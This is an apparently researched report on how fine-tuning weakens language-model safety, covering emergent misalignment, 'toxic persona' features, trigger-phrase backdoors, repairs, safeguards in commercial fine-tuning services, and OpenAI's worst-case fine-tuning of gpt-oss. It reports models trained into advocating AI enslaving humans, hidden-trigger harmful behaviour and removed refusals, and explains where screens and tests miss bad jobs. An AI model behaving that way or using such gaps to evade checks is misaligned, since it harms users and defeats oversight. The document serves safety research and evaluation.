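Fine-tuning on the same chat summaries did almost no damage to the safety training of Gemma, a small Google model, but a great deal to that of both Llamas. In the 2023 experiments on Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Guo and colleagues report the highest figure, up to 85.7% after 100 harmless examples, on models that started near zero. These results vary too much to give one number for the effect of harmless fine-tuning, so a developer has to measure its own model on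 the kinds of data its customers use.

It would help to know which harmless examples weaken a model's safety training. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it shifts the model's internal activity towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples lost much of their safety, while those trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones sometimes became safer. Guo and colleagues instead ranked examples by how much the weight updates they produced conflicted with safety. They found that examples from the top of the ranking, the bottom and a random sample all did comparable harm.

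These findings are compatible if the first ranking captures something the second misses. If so, a provider could protect ordinary customers by dropping a few examples, but it would have to choose the right score, and the second study shows that a plausible one can fail.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that stops refusing harmful requests is more useful to people who make them. Some fine-tuning also makes a model produce harmful output for people who didn't ask for it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They first reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published the 2026 paper.

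Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that contained security holes, without pointing out the holes. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also said that AI should enslave humans and gave violent or illegal advice in reply to innocent questions. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1.

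Three control groups narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code in the same format did not have a similar effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Training on the same insecure code did not have a similar effect either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the answers and not just from the code. The third control, a model trained to stop refusing harmful requests, complied with them but did not show the same broadly malicious behavior. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.

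The 20% figure overstates how often the model would misbehave in general, because the researchers picked the eight questions to show interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. That rate would still be alarming in a product.

### A villain in the training text

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after training on bad answers. They then tested the top 1,000 one at a time by adding each feature to the model's activity and observing the model's answers.

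Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

Such a feature might grow because it helps the model fit the fine-tuning data. A model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including people who give bad advice on purpose. Strengthening one of those characters lowers the loss by making the bad answers in the file more probable, but it also brings out the character's views on other subjects, such as crime and world domination.

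*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in healthy models and brought the rates in misaligned models back close to their original levels. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

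Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so the loss of safety training does not fully explain it. They also produced it through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This matters for reinforcement fine-tuning because the customer's file may contain only harmless questions even when the grader rewards wrong answers. Better pretraining doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pretraining data differed in how it described AI, and all four became misaligned on each of three bad datasets.

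### Replications in 2026

The largest replication had more mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, then used 240 test prompts to compare each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open-weight models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three more did so in one of the two runs.

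The effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. A few very large models drive that correlation, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. The choice of bad data mattered at least as much as model size. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code became misaligned. A reviewer who ran only the insecure-code test on a mid-sized model could easily miss the effect.

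The two teams reached different conclusions about stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became broadly misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping an average of 93% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues studied a different model, with 32 billion parameters, and concluded that early stopping would not be a simple fix because the model kept improving at the task after the misalignment had begun. Early stopping also mostly failed in Schreiber and Goldstein's study when models were trained on medical advice.

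Early stopping is also less useful than it seems for a customer who uploaded faulty code by accident. The 93% measures how well the model has learned to write insecure code, a skill that customer doesn't want it to keep.

Tests by outside researchers lag behind the newest closed models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4.1 in June because it was the largest frontier model available for fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service. If emergent misalignment keeps growing with model ability, it would be worst in the models that outsiders cannot fine-tune.

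### Malicious, careless and ordinary customers

A malicious customer trying to remove a model's refusals will adapt to whatever checks the provider runs. Testers therefore have to try to beat those checks themselves, because results from typical customer data don't show how well the checks work against an adversary. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test instructions without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it.

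A careless customer wants a good model but uploads bad material, perhaps years of unreviewed code or incorrect support answers. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers in the training data were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona became more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the ordinary misalignment test still detected no misalignment.

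Careless customers can also make a model misaligned by training it on another model's output. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned, had it produce sequences of numbers, and removed every number with an evil association, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, even though a person checking the file would have seen only numbers.

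To detect this kind of damage, the tester has to ask innocent, open-ended questions and look for malice in the answers. A list of harmful requests is the wrong test, because a misaligned model may still refuse them. It helps to put some of the questions in the format of the customer's own data, because Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when the test resembled the training examples.

Researchers don't yet know how often careless customers cause this in practice. Most of the experiments used bad examples written by another model. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

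An ordinary customer has done nothing wrong, and the training file may contain nothing that a screener should reject. The useful test is therefore to compare the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, using a range of typical files and reporting results for each category of harm. This test needs the fewest resources to run, and the GPT-4.1 result suggests that it would still find changes in refusals.

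### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to mix safety examples (harmful requests followed by refusals) into the customer's file. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the share of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the harmless Alpaca data, 500 safety examples cut it from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 cut it slightly less. In every case the model remained less safe than before tuning. The team did not measure whether the safety examples made the model less useful.

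Another approach changes the training itself. In 2024 Qi and colleagues proposed holding the first few tokens of each answer close to the original model while leaving the rest free. They multiply the correction for each token by

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is the log of the token's original probability minus the log of its current one, and β sets how tight the constraint is. At the start d is zero and w is 1, as in normal training. Suppose training has made a token ten times more likely. With β = 2, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, w falls to 0.02 and learning almost stops. With β = 0.1, used from the sixth token on, w is still 0.89.

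On Llama-2, constrained tuning kept harmful answers to 4.6% after training on 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% under normal tuning. It lowered the score for chat summaries slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1. The loss was larger in maths, where normal tuning raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and constrained tuning raised it only to 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. On Gemma, constrained tuning did not reduce maths accuracy relative to normal tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead restricts updates so that they preserve the internal structure behind refusals, and reports much better safety after maths training with competitive maths scores.

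A provider can also repair the model after the customer's training. Zhang and colleagues briefly trained a fine-tuned model on a single example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, which an algorithm had chosen from 256 candidates. They compared this method with earlier ones on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that had been fine-tuned on database queries.

| Repair | Harmful answers | Database-query score | General knowledge score | Extra GPU hours |
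|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before tuning | 0.0% | 14.9 | 45.8 | |
| Tuned, no repair | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8 | |
| Safety examples during tuning (Lisa) | 12.0% | 94.3 | 44.6 | 0.20 |
| Safety examples with a hidden trigger (BackdoorAlign) | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2 | 0.21 |
| Constraint on the first tokens | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.3 | 0.25 |
| Removing harmful weights afterwards (Antidote) | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1 | 0.04 |
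| Resetting some weights afterwards (DirectionAlign) | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9 | 1.33 |
| One safety example afterwards | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8 | 0.02 |

The team developed the winning method themselves, which is a reason for some caution, although their results for the constraint on first tokens almost match those its inventors published. On GPT-4.1 they had to use ten examples, the minimum OpenAI accepted. Harmful answers fell from 12.4% to zero, and the database score fell from 100 to 99.8.

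The repair returns a model to roughly its original level of safety, which may be low. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 23.6% of requests before any tuning, and to 16.4% after training on harmful examples and then the repair. The scores in the table would also barely change if a model began refusing harmless but sensitive questions, a side effect of fine-tuning that Li and colleagues count as a safety failure.

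Emergent misalignment can be just as easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o version trained on insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Only one ambiguous case of misalignment remained. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%. Schreiber and Goldstein tested a lower learning rate as an option for customers who can't stop training early. Cutting it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

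### Whether a repair lasts

These repairs may well be superficial. If one example can restore refusals because the model never lost the underlying knowledge, another hundred harmless examples can probably override them again. The figures above describe models immediately after repair, and some services let customers fine-tune the same model again.

The OpenAI results have a similar weakness. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps of corrective training. The model retrained on health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training on unrelated data mainly suppresses broad misbehaviour and does less to reverse its cause. They warn against assuming that light retraining would fix other kinds of misalignment.

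Hostile prompts can sometimes bring out misaligned behaviour that a normal test misses. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training two large models before misalignment appeared, then tested them with hostile prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a copy trained on secure code. Qwen3-235B had passed the normal test but behaved much like the fully misaligned version.

Strengthening a model before fine-tuning does not remove the need for repairs afterwards. In 2024 Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal even after it had begun a harmful answer. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of such an answer then succeeded 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. Fine-tuning on harmless data also did less damage to the model's safety, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo it. Li and colleagues found that defences applied before, during or after fine-tuning rarely worked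 against attacks made at the other stages.

A provider that runs the training itself can add a repair to the end of every job, which someone who releases weights cannot do. The repair takes a minute or two of computing, and the customer can remove it only by further training on the same service. The provider would therefore have to repeat the repair after each new job and test the result with hostile prompts as well as plain ones.

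## Testing a fine-tuning service before customers get it

The provider of a fine-tuning service can vet customers, screen the files they upload, protect the model's refusals during training, repair the model afterwards, test the finished model and filter its answers once people use it. Before launch, someone has to find out what each check catches and how often it hinders honest customers.

Microsoft described its checks in some detail when it opened a public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning in May 2024. A Microsoft employee posting as AliciaFrame (2024) wrote in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* that customers worried about removing the model's protections by accident. Microsoft also wanted to stop people from removing them on purpose.

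### Vetting the customer

Before the public preview, Microsoft tried the service for six months with early adopters, who used it for translation, code, tone and formatting. A trial like this can show whether ordinary training files weaken refusals, but it shows less about misuse because a company presumably picks early customers it trusts. In its announcement, Microsoft praised what these customers built but didn't mention how many of their models failed a safety test.

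OpenAI ran a shorter trial for GPT-4o, working with a few partners for a couple of months before it opened fine-tuning to developers on every paid tier in August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). It was stricter with its reasoning model o4-mini. Only "verified organizations" could use reinforcement fine-tuning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. To verify an organization, someone had to upload photos of an identity document and of their own face. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, an Alignment Forum post, describes going through the process and being accepted at once.

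An identity check that quick can establish who a customer is, but it reveals little about what they plan to do. It will deter some people who don't want misuse traced back to them and make it harder for banned customers to return under new names. Malicious people with clean records will still pass, and so will careless customers. The burden on honest customers is small, except for those who can't or won't provide a photo of their face.

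Amazon and Anthropic started with a slower check. When fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku opened as a preview in July 2024, customers had to request access through their AWS account team or a support ticket, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). An account manager can ask what the model is for, though this probably favours large companies that already have an account manager. By November, customers could start a fine-tuning job themselves from Amazon's console.

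### Screening the uploaded data

Microsoft screens each file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training. If the screen finds anything above a set severity level, the job fails. The customer gets a message naming the categories, isn't charged for the failed job, and can fix the file and try again. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filter. Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives the severity level or explains whether one bad example is enough to fail a large file.

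The number of bad examples needed to fail a file matters a lot. Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 examples, 20 of them harmful, and the screen flags 95% of harmful examples and 1% of harmless ones. The provider then gets about 119 flags, 19 for harmful examples and about 100 for harmless ones.

If a single flag fails the job, this screen will reject nearly every large file, clean or not. Even a clean file of 100 examples would have only a 37% chance of passing (0.99^100). The provider could instead allow a certain number of flags. A clean file of 10,000 examples produces about 100 flags, give or take 10, and a file of that size with 20 harmful examples produces about 119, with the same spread. A limit of 120 flags would fail only about 2% of clean files but would also let through more than half of the files with 20 harmful examples.

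A provider therefore needs a screen with far fewer false alarms, or a second check of whatever the first screen flags. One person could read 119 flagged examples in an afternoon, but the same screen would raise about 100,000 false flags on a file of ten million text examples, the most Google Cloud accepted in one file for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it screened the training data with its Moderation API, a general tool for classifying harmful text, and with a system that used GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*. A second screen helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

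Screens also work better on some subjects than others. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* scores a moderation model on a scale where 1 means the model could find every harmful text without a false alarm. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content but 0.747 for advice on illegal acts and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. Part of the gap may come from how common each category was in the test data, because that affects the score. Even so, a single accuracy figure for a screen could hide poor performance in one category.

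False alarms do the most harm to honest customers whose work involves unpleasant material. Anthropic demonstrated fine-tuning by training Haiku to moderate forum comments, which raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. The training file presumably contained plenty of insults, threats and explicit comments, the material a screen is meant to catch. Screening each comment together with its answer would reduce false alarms here, because the answers are only labels.

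Some customers never learn why their file was rejected. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that the company had rejected a "clean, fully policy-compliant" file as unsafe, and that many others had reported the same error with GPT-4.1 models. Outsiders can't tell how many of these rejections were mistakes without seeing the files. Microsoft's messages are more useful because they name the category, but attackers can use that information too.

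Microsoft doesn't store training data for these checks and logs only whether the model is deployable. This protects customers' business records, but it presumably makes it harder for Microsoft to find out later what the checks missed.

Even a perfect screen for harmful training data would pass harmless files that weaken refusals. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider also has to check the grader. Google Cloud lets customers combine up to 16 scoring functions, including programs they write themselves. Before training, the provider could run each grader on known good and bad answers to see which ones it rewards.

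### Protecting safety during training

In its announcement for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic wrote that its fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". This is a strong claim, given how much less safe other models became after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Anthropic didn't describe the technique or publish test results, and customers had no way to check the claim.

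A provider can add examples of refusals to the customer's file, restrict how the weights change, or repair the model afterwards. These methods don't depend on spotting bad data, so they can protect customers whose harmless files a screen has to let through. They are less reliable against someone who trains a model to be harmful on purpose. They may also leave honest customers with a smaller improvement on their task, or with a model that refuses harmless questions.

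Li and colleagues found that how well a defence works depends on the model's architecture and the state of its safety training. A provider that adds a new base model to its service therefore has to repeat its tests on typical files, with and without the defence.

Amazon's early-stopping option for Haiku ends training when the model stops improving on the customer's own validation examples, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock*. This is no substitute for testing refusals, because those examples measure the customer's task and don't cover refusals unless the customer happens to include some.

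### Testing the finished model

After training, Microsoft's system holds simulated conversations with the new model and scores its answers in the same four categories as the training file. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. In its sample message, Microsoft tells the customer that the model scored above the threshold for violence and self-harm, and asks them to review the data and resubmit the job. The customer isn't charged for the training run. Microsoft doesn't give the number of conversations or the acceptable rate of harmful answers.

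OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 categories, including illegal acts, propaganda, sensitive data and several kinds of hate and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, each category has its own pass mark, and failing any one blocks the model. The customer can see which ones the model failed. OpenAI's longer list is useful because GPT-3.5 Turbo lost the most safety on subjects such as malware and fraud, which don't fit easily into Microsoft's four categories.

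A clean test result also proves less than it seems to. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, its chance of passing n independent prompts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that passes all 200 test prompts could still fail on about 1.5% of requests, or one in every 67. If the 200 prompts cover 13 categories, each category gets about 15, and passing all 15 shows only that the failure rate in that category is probably below 18%.

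Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand requests would take about 3,000 answers with no failures. If each answer were 500 tokens long, generating them would cost about $90 at Microsoft's 2024 list price for GPT-4 output, compared with $102 for an hour of training. Scoring the answers would cost extra, but a provider could afford tests of this size.

The bound holds only for prompts like those in the test, so 200 refused requests for weapons advice put no limit on emergent misalignment.

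A provider would do better to compare each tuned model with its base model on the same prompts than to require a perfect score. Even before tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a failure rate of 1.8%, which would give it less than a 3% chance of passing 200 prompts without a failure. A zero-failure rule would therefore block nearly every tuned version, including those no worse than the original.

Retries also complicate the test because they raise a model's chance of passing. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 13% chance of completing 200 prompts without a failure. If each attempt uses fresh prompts, the model has about an even chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Honest customers need retries because a good model will sometimes fail the test. The provider can allow them and still consider the results of all the attempts together.

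Safety tests can go wrong. In another OpenAI forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that GPT-4.1 mini failed after being retrained with the same settings on a dataset that had passed before. The data consisted of questions about data analysis paired with plans for answering them. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. A provider could catch such errors earlier by running every new version of its test on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

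Automated auditors may eventually do better than a fixed list of prompts. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training file and the original and tuned models, and asked it to score the danger from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful and five harmless models. The table gives the share of audits of harmful models in which the agent detected the problem.

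| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| File, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the file | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The agent did much better when it could read the file and use what it found to question the model, which is a reason to give testers access to both. The 56.2% figure is fragile, though, because there were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools. A 1% false-alarm rate is therefore a single audit, and excluding it cuts detection to 6.2%. Some of the false alarms were also partly right, because the agent had noticed real, unintended damage to the safety of harmless models.

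Even if the figures held up, the agent shouldn't reject customers by itself. If one job in 1,000 were malicious, 100,000 jobs would include 100 malicious ones. The agent would flag about 56 of those and about 1,000 benign ones, so a person would have to review each flagged job.

### Filtering requests and answers

A filter is a separate program that checks each request and answer and blocks the harmful ones. Microsoft's default filters cover the same four categories as its fine-tuning checks, plus protected material and prompt injection. Google's filters block harmful output but don't change how the model behaves, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. This separation helps a fine-tuning service because a customer's training changes the model but not the filter, so answers are still filtered even if the model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

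Filters work best on obviously harmful answers. They are likely to miss subtle security holes in code or slightly wrong health advice, which careless customers can train a model to produce. False alarms also disrupt honest customers more than a rejected file does, because they can recur every day the product is in use. A crime-fiction publisher or a hospital may have good reason to want looser settings.

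Microsoft describes all its filter policies as configurable, while Google Cloud lets customers adjust only some of its filters. A reviewer should test tuned models with the loosest settings a customer can choose, since the defaults won't protect everyone.

OpenAI also monitors how people use tuned models. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may block users over suspicious biology or chemistry activity. Monitoring can catch misuse that a test before launch would miss, but only after the misuse has begun.

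### What the companies disclosed

The table compares the checks each company described when it launched a service or in its guides. A dash means these descriptions don't mention the check, though the company may still have had it.

| Service | Access | Data screen | Protection in training | Test of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI, 2023 | Private beta, then general | Moderation API and GPT-4 | – | – |
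| GPT-4, Microsoft, 2024 | Six-month private preview, then public preview | Four categories | – | Simulated conversations, four categories |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI, 2024 | All paid tiers | – | – | Continuous automated tests |
| o4-mini, OpenAI, 2025 | Identity check | – | – | Safety checks on all tuned models |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic and Amazon, 2024 | On request, then general | – | Unspecified technique | – |
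| Gemini, Google, 2026 | Google Cloud customers | – | – | Optional, designed by the customer |

In its launch post, AWS said each customer gets a private copy of Haiku and can try it in the console, but it didn't describe any safety test. Similarly, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes how customers can schedule an evaluation after training and choose what it measures, and the sample code measures fluency.

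Both companies may well have run checks that they left out of these pages. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), which compared seven AI companies, recorded safety mitigations for both the Haiku and the Gemini services. But like OpenAI and Microsoft, the two companies did not publish how many harmful files or unsafe models their checks caught in testing, so outsiders can compare the lists of checks but not how well the checks work.

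### Judging the service as a whole

Researchers have gotten harmful fine-tuning past layered checks like these, so a reviewer can't approve the service based only on separate results for each check. Testers have to go through the whole process as a customer would, from opening an account to sending requests to the finished model, and count how often they get a harmful answer.

Multiplying the checks' separate miss rates can badly understate how many bad jobs get past all of them. Suppose the data screen misses half of the bad jobs, the model test misses a fifth and the filter misses a tenth. If the mistakes were independent, only 1% of bad jobs would get past all three. If every job that the filter misses also gets past the other two, the figure is 10%. Microsoft's three checks rely on the same four categories, so they are likely to miss some of the same jobs.

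Some unsafe models will get through, and the damage they cause depends on what they can do and who has them. A provider can therefore limit the damage by keeping its most capable model out of the service, or by offering it only to customers it has vetted closely. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic allowed fine-tuning only of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and that Google offered fine-tuning of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

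The same comparison lists DeepSeek and Meta as releasing the full weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards. The restriction is therefore most useful when the closed model can do something dangerous that the best open-weight models can't.

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. Its *Deprecations* page gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions, and OpenAI's guide listed no other model for reinforcement fine-tuning. The company doesn't present these closures as a safety measure. It still advises customers to run their own evaluations of tuned models, but it scheduled its Evals platform, which they could use for that, to close on 30 November.

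Google dropped fine-tuning from its Gemini API for developers in May 2025, according to its *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, but kept it in its cloud platform for businesses. In April, Microsoft (2026) instead expanded customers' options by making o4-mini training available from more than 13 regions and adding new models that could serve as graders.

Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, argued that closed models with a fine-tuning service are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile" than policy debates assumed. That was a fair warning when a few cents of fine-tuning could undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a provider can still improve its checks later, unlike a company that has released its weights.

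There is also a good case for wide access. NI, which makes test equipment, trained GPT-4 on LabVIEW, its graphical programming language. It reported that the tuned model did at least twice as well on its internal measures as the best alternatives it had tried, including fine-tuned open-source models. SK Telecom reported a 73% increase in positive feedback on its support agents' answers after tuning Haiku. Both results come from announcements meant to sell the services, so they are probably better than a typical customer's.

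Many customers may not need the strongest model. Microsoft's *Announcing fine-tuning for customization and support for new models in Azure AI* reports that Khan Academy tuned Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and found it better than other models at spotting and fixing students' maths mistakes. A rule that kept frontier models out of the service would do little harm to a customer like that, though it would have harmed NI more.

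Safety research depends on access too. The Alignment Forum post about o4-mini encouraged safety researchers to use the service, and outside researchers needed OpenAI's fine-tuning service to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. If a provider admits only established businesses, fewer people can find such problems before a customer runs into them. The provider could let anyone fine-tune small models if their jobs pass the automatic checks, and offer stronger models to businesses and researchers who identify themselves and explain what they want to train.

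## Estimating the worst that fine-tuning could produce

A fine-tuning service's checks matter more when a customer who got past all of them could do more harm with the model. Refusal tests don't measure that potential harm. A model that knows little about viruses is not much help to someone who wants to make one, even if it never refuses, while a more capable model may be dangerous as soon as its refusals are gone. Developers estimate this danger through worst-case fine-tuning, in which they act as the attacker and train their own model to be as harmful as they can make it.

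### Why developers remove the refusals first

Refusals hide a model's capabilities. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and gave it some biology training, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

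*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of the model, criticized other developers for reporting only how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the released version, which a determined attacker has no reason to leave unchanged.

Any result from worst-case fine-tuning is a lower limit on what the model can do. A reviewer wants to know the highest score the model could reach with any training method available to an attacker. The developer can try only some of those methods, so the true maximum is at least as high as the best score it finds. A failed attempt to make a model dangerous doesn't prove that a better attempt would fail, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is too generous in saying that such tests give "tighter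 upper bounds" than ordinary ones.

The limit applies to test scores, and a high score on written questions doesn't show that anyone could do the work in a laboratory. A worst-case result can therefore overstate the danger even when it understates the model's ability.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and good training infrastructure, could collect specialist data, and could spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it.

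OpenAI studied how dangerous fine-tuning could make gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. It also tracks whether a model can speed up AI research, but left that out of the study because gpt-oss was far from the danger level and OpenAI doubted that a little more training would change this.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it reasoned and to answer specialist questions. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they built extra training data for that skill.

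They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a stronger closed model, and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

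| Biology test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after worst-case fine-tuning | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above experts | Lower | About the same |
| Little-known practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below experts | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below experts | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
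| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below experts | Lower | Clearly above all three |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 ahead on the multiple-choice test as well, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points. The study's results are for a near-final version of the model, and the card's are for the released one. A difference of about a point in either direction probably means little.

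SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the worst-case versions did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its improvement was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as bad time management and clumsy use of tools.

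An attacker can also simply try again. The researchers estimated the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in k attempts with the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α shows how far the attempts are independent. With p = 5% and fully independent attempts (α = 1), 27 tries would give a 75% chance of success. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so that α = 0.5, it would need about 730. From the actual scores, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. That might suit someone searching public code for security holes, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

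OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The evidence supports only the claim that a well-resourced team at OpenAI could not get gpt-oss to High capability with the methods it tried in 2025. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was small, their tools were basic, and an attacker could add back the hazardous documents they had filtered out of pretraining. They partly tested the last concern by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly able model. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining but not in o4-mini's, and the two models did about equally well in biology. Adding the data back may therefore help an attacker little, but that would also mean that halving it had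 provided little protection.

### What the outside reviewers were asked

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. It added training data on protocol errors and created TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online.

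METR's review had a narrow scope. According to METR (2025), OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and didn't ask METR to judge whether to release the weights. METR also didn't consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes its own version.

METR's main remaining concern was what "High" meant. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA as the exception, so that one test seemed to matter a great deal. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

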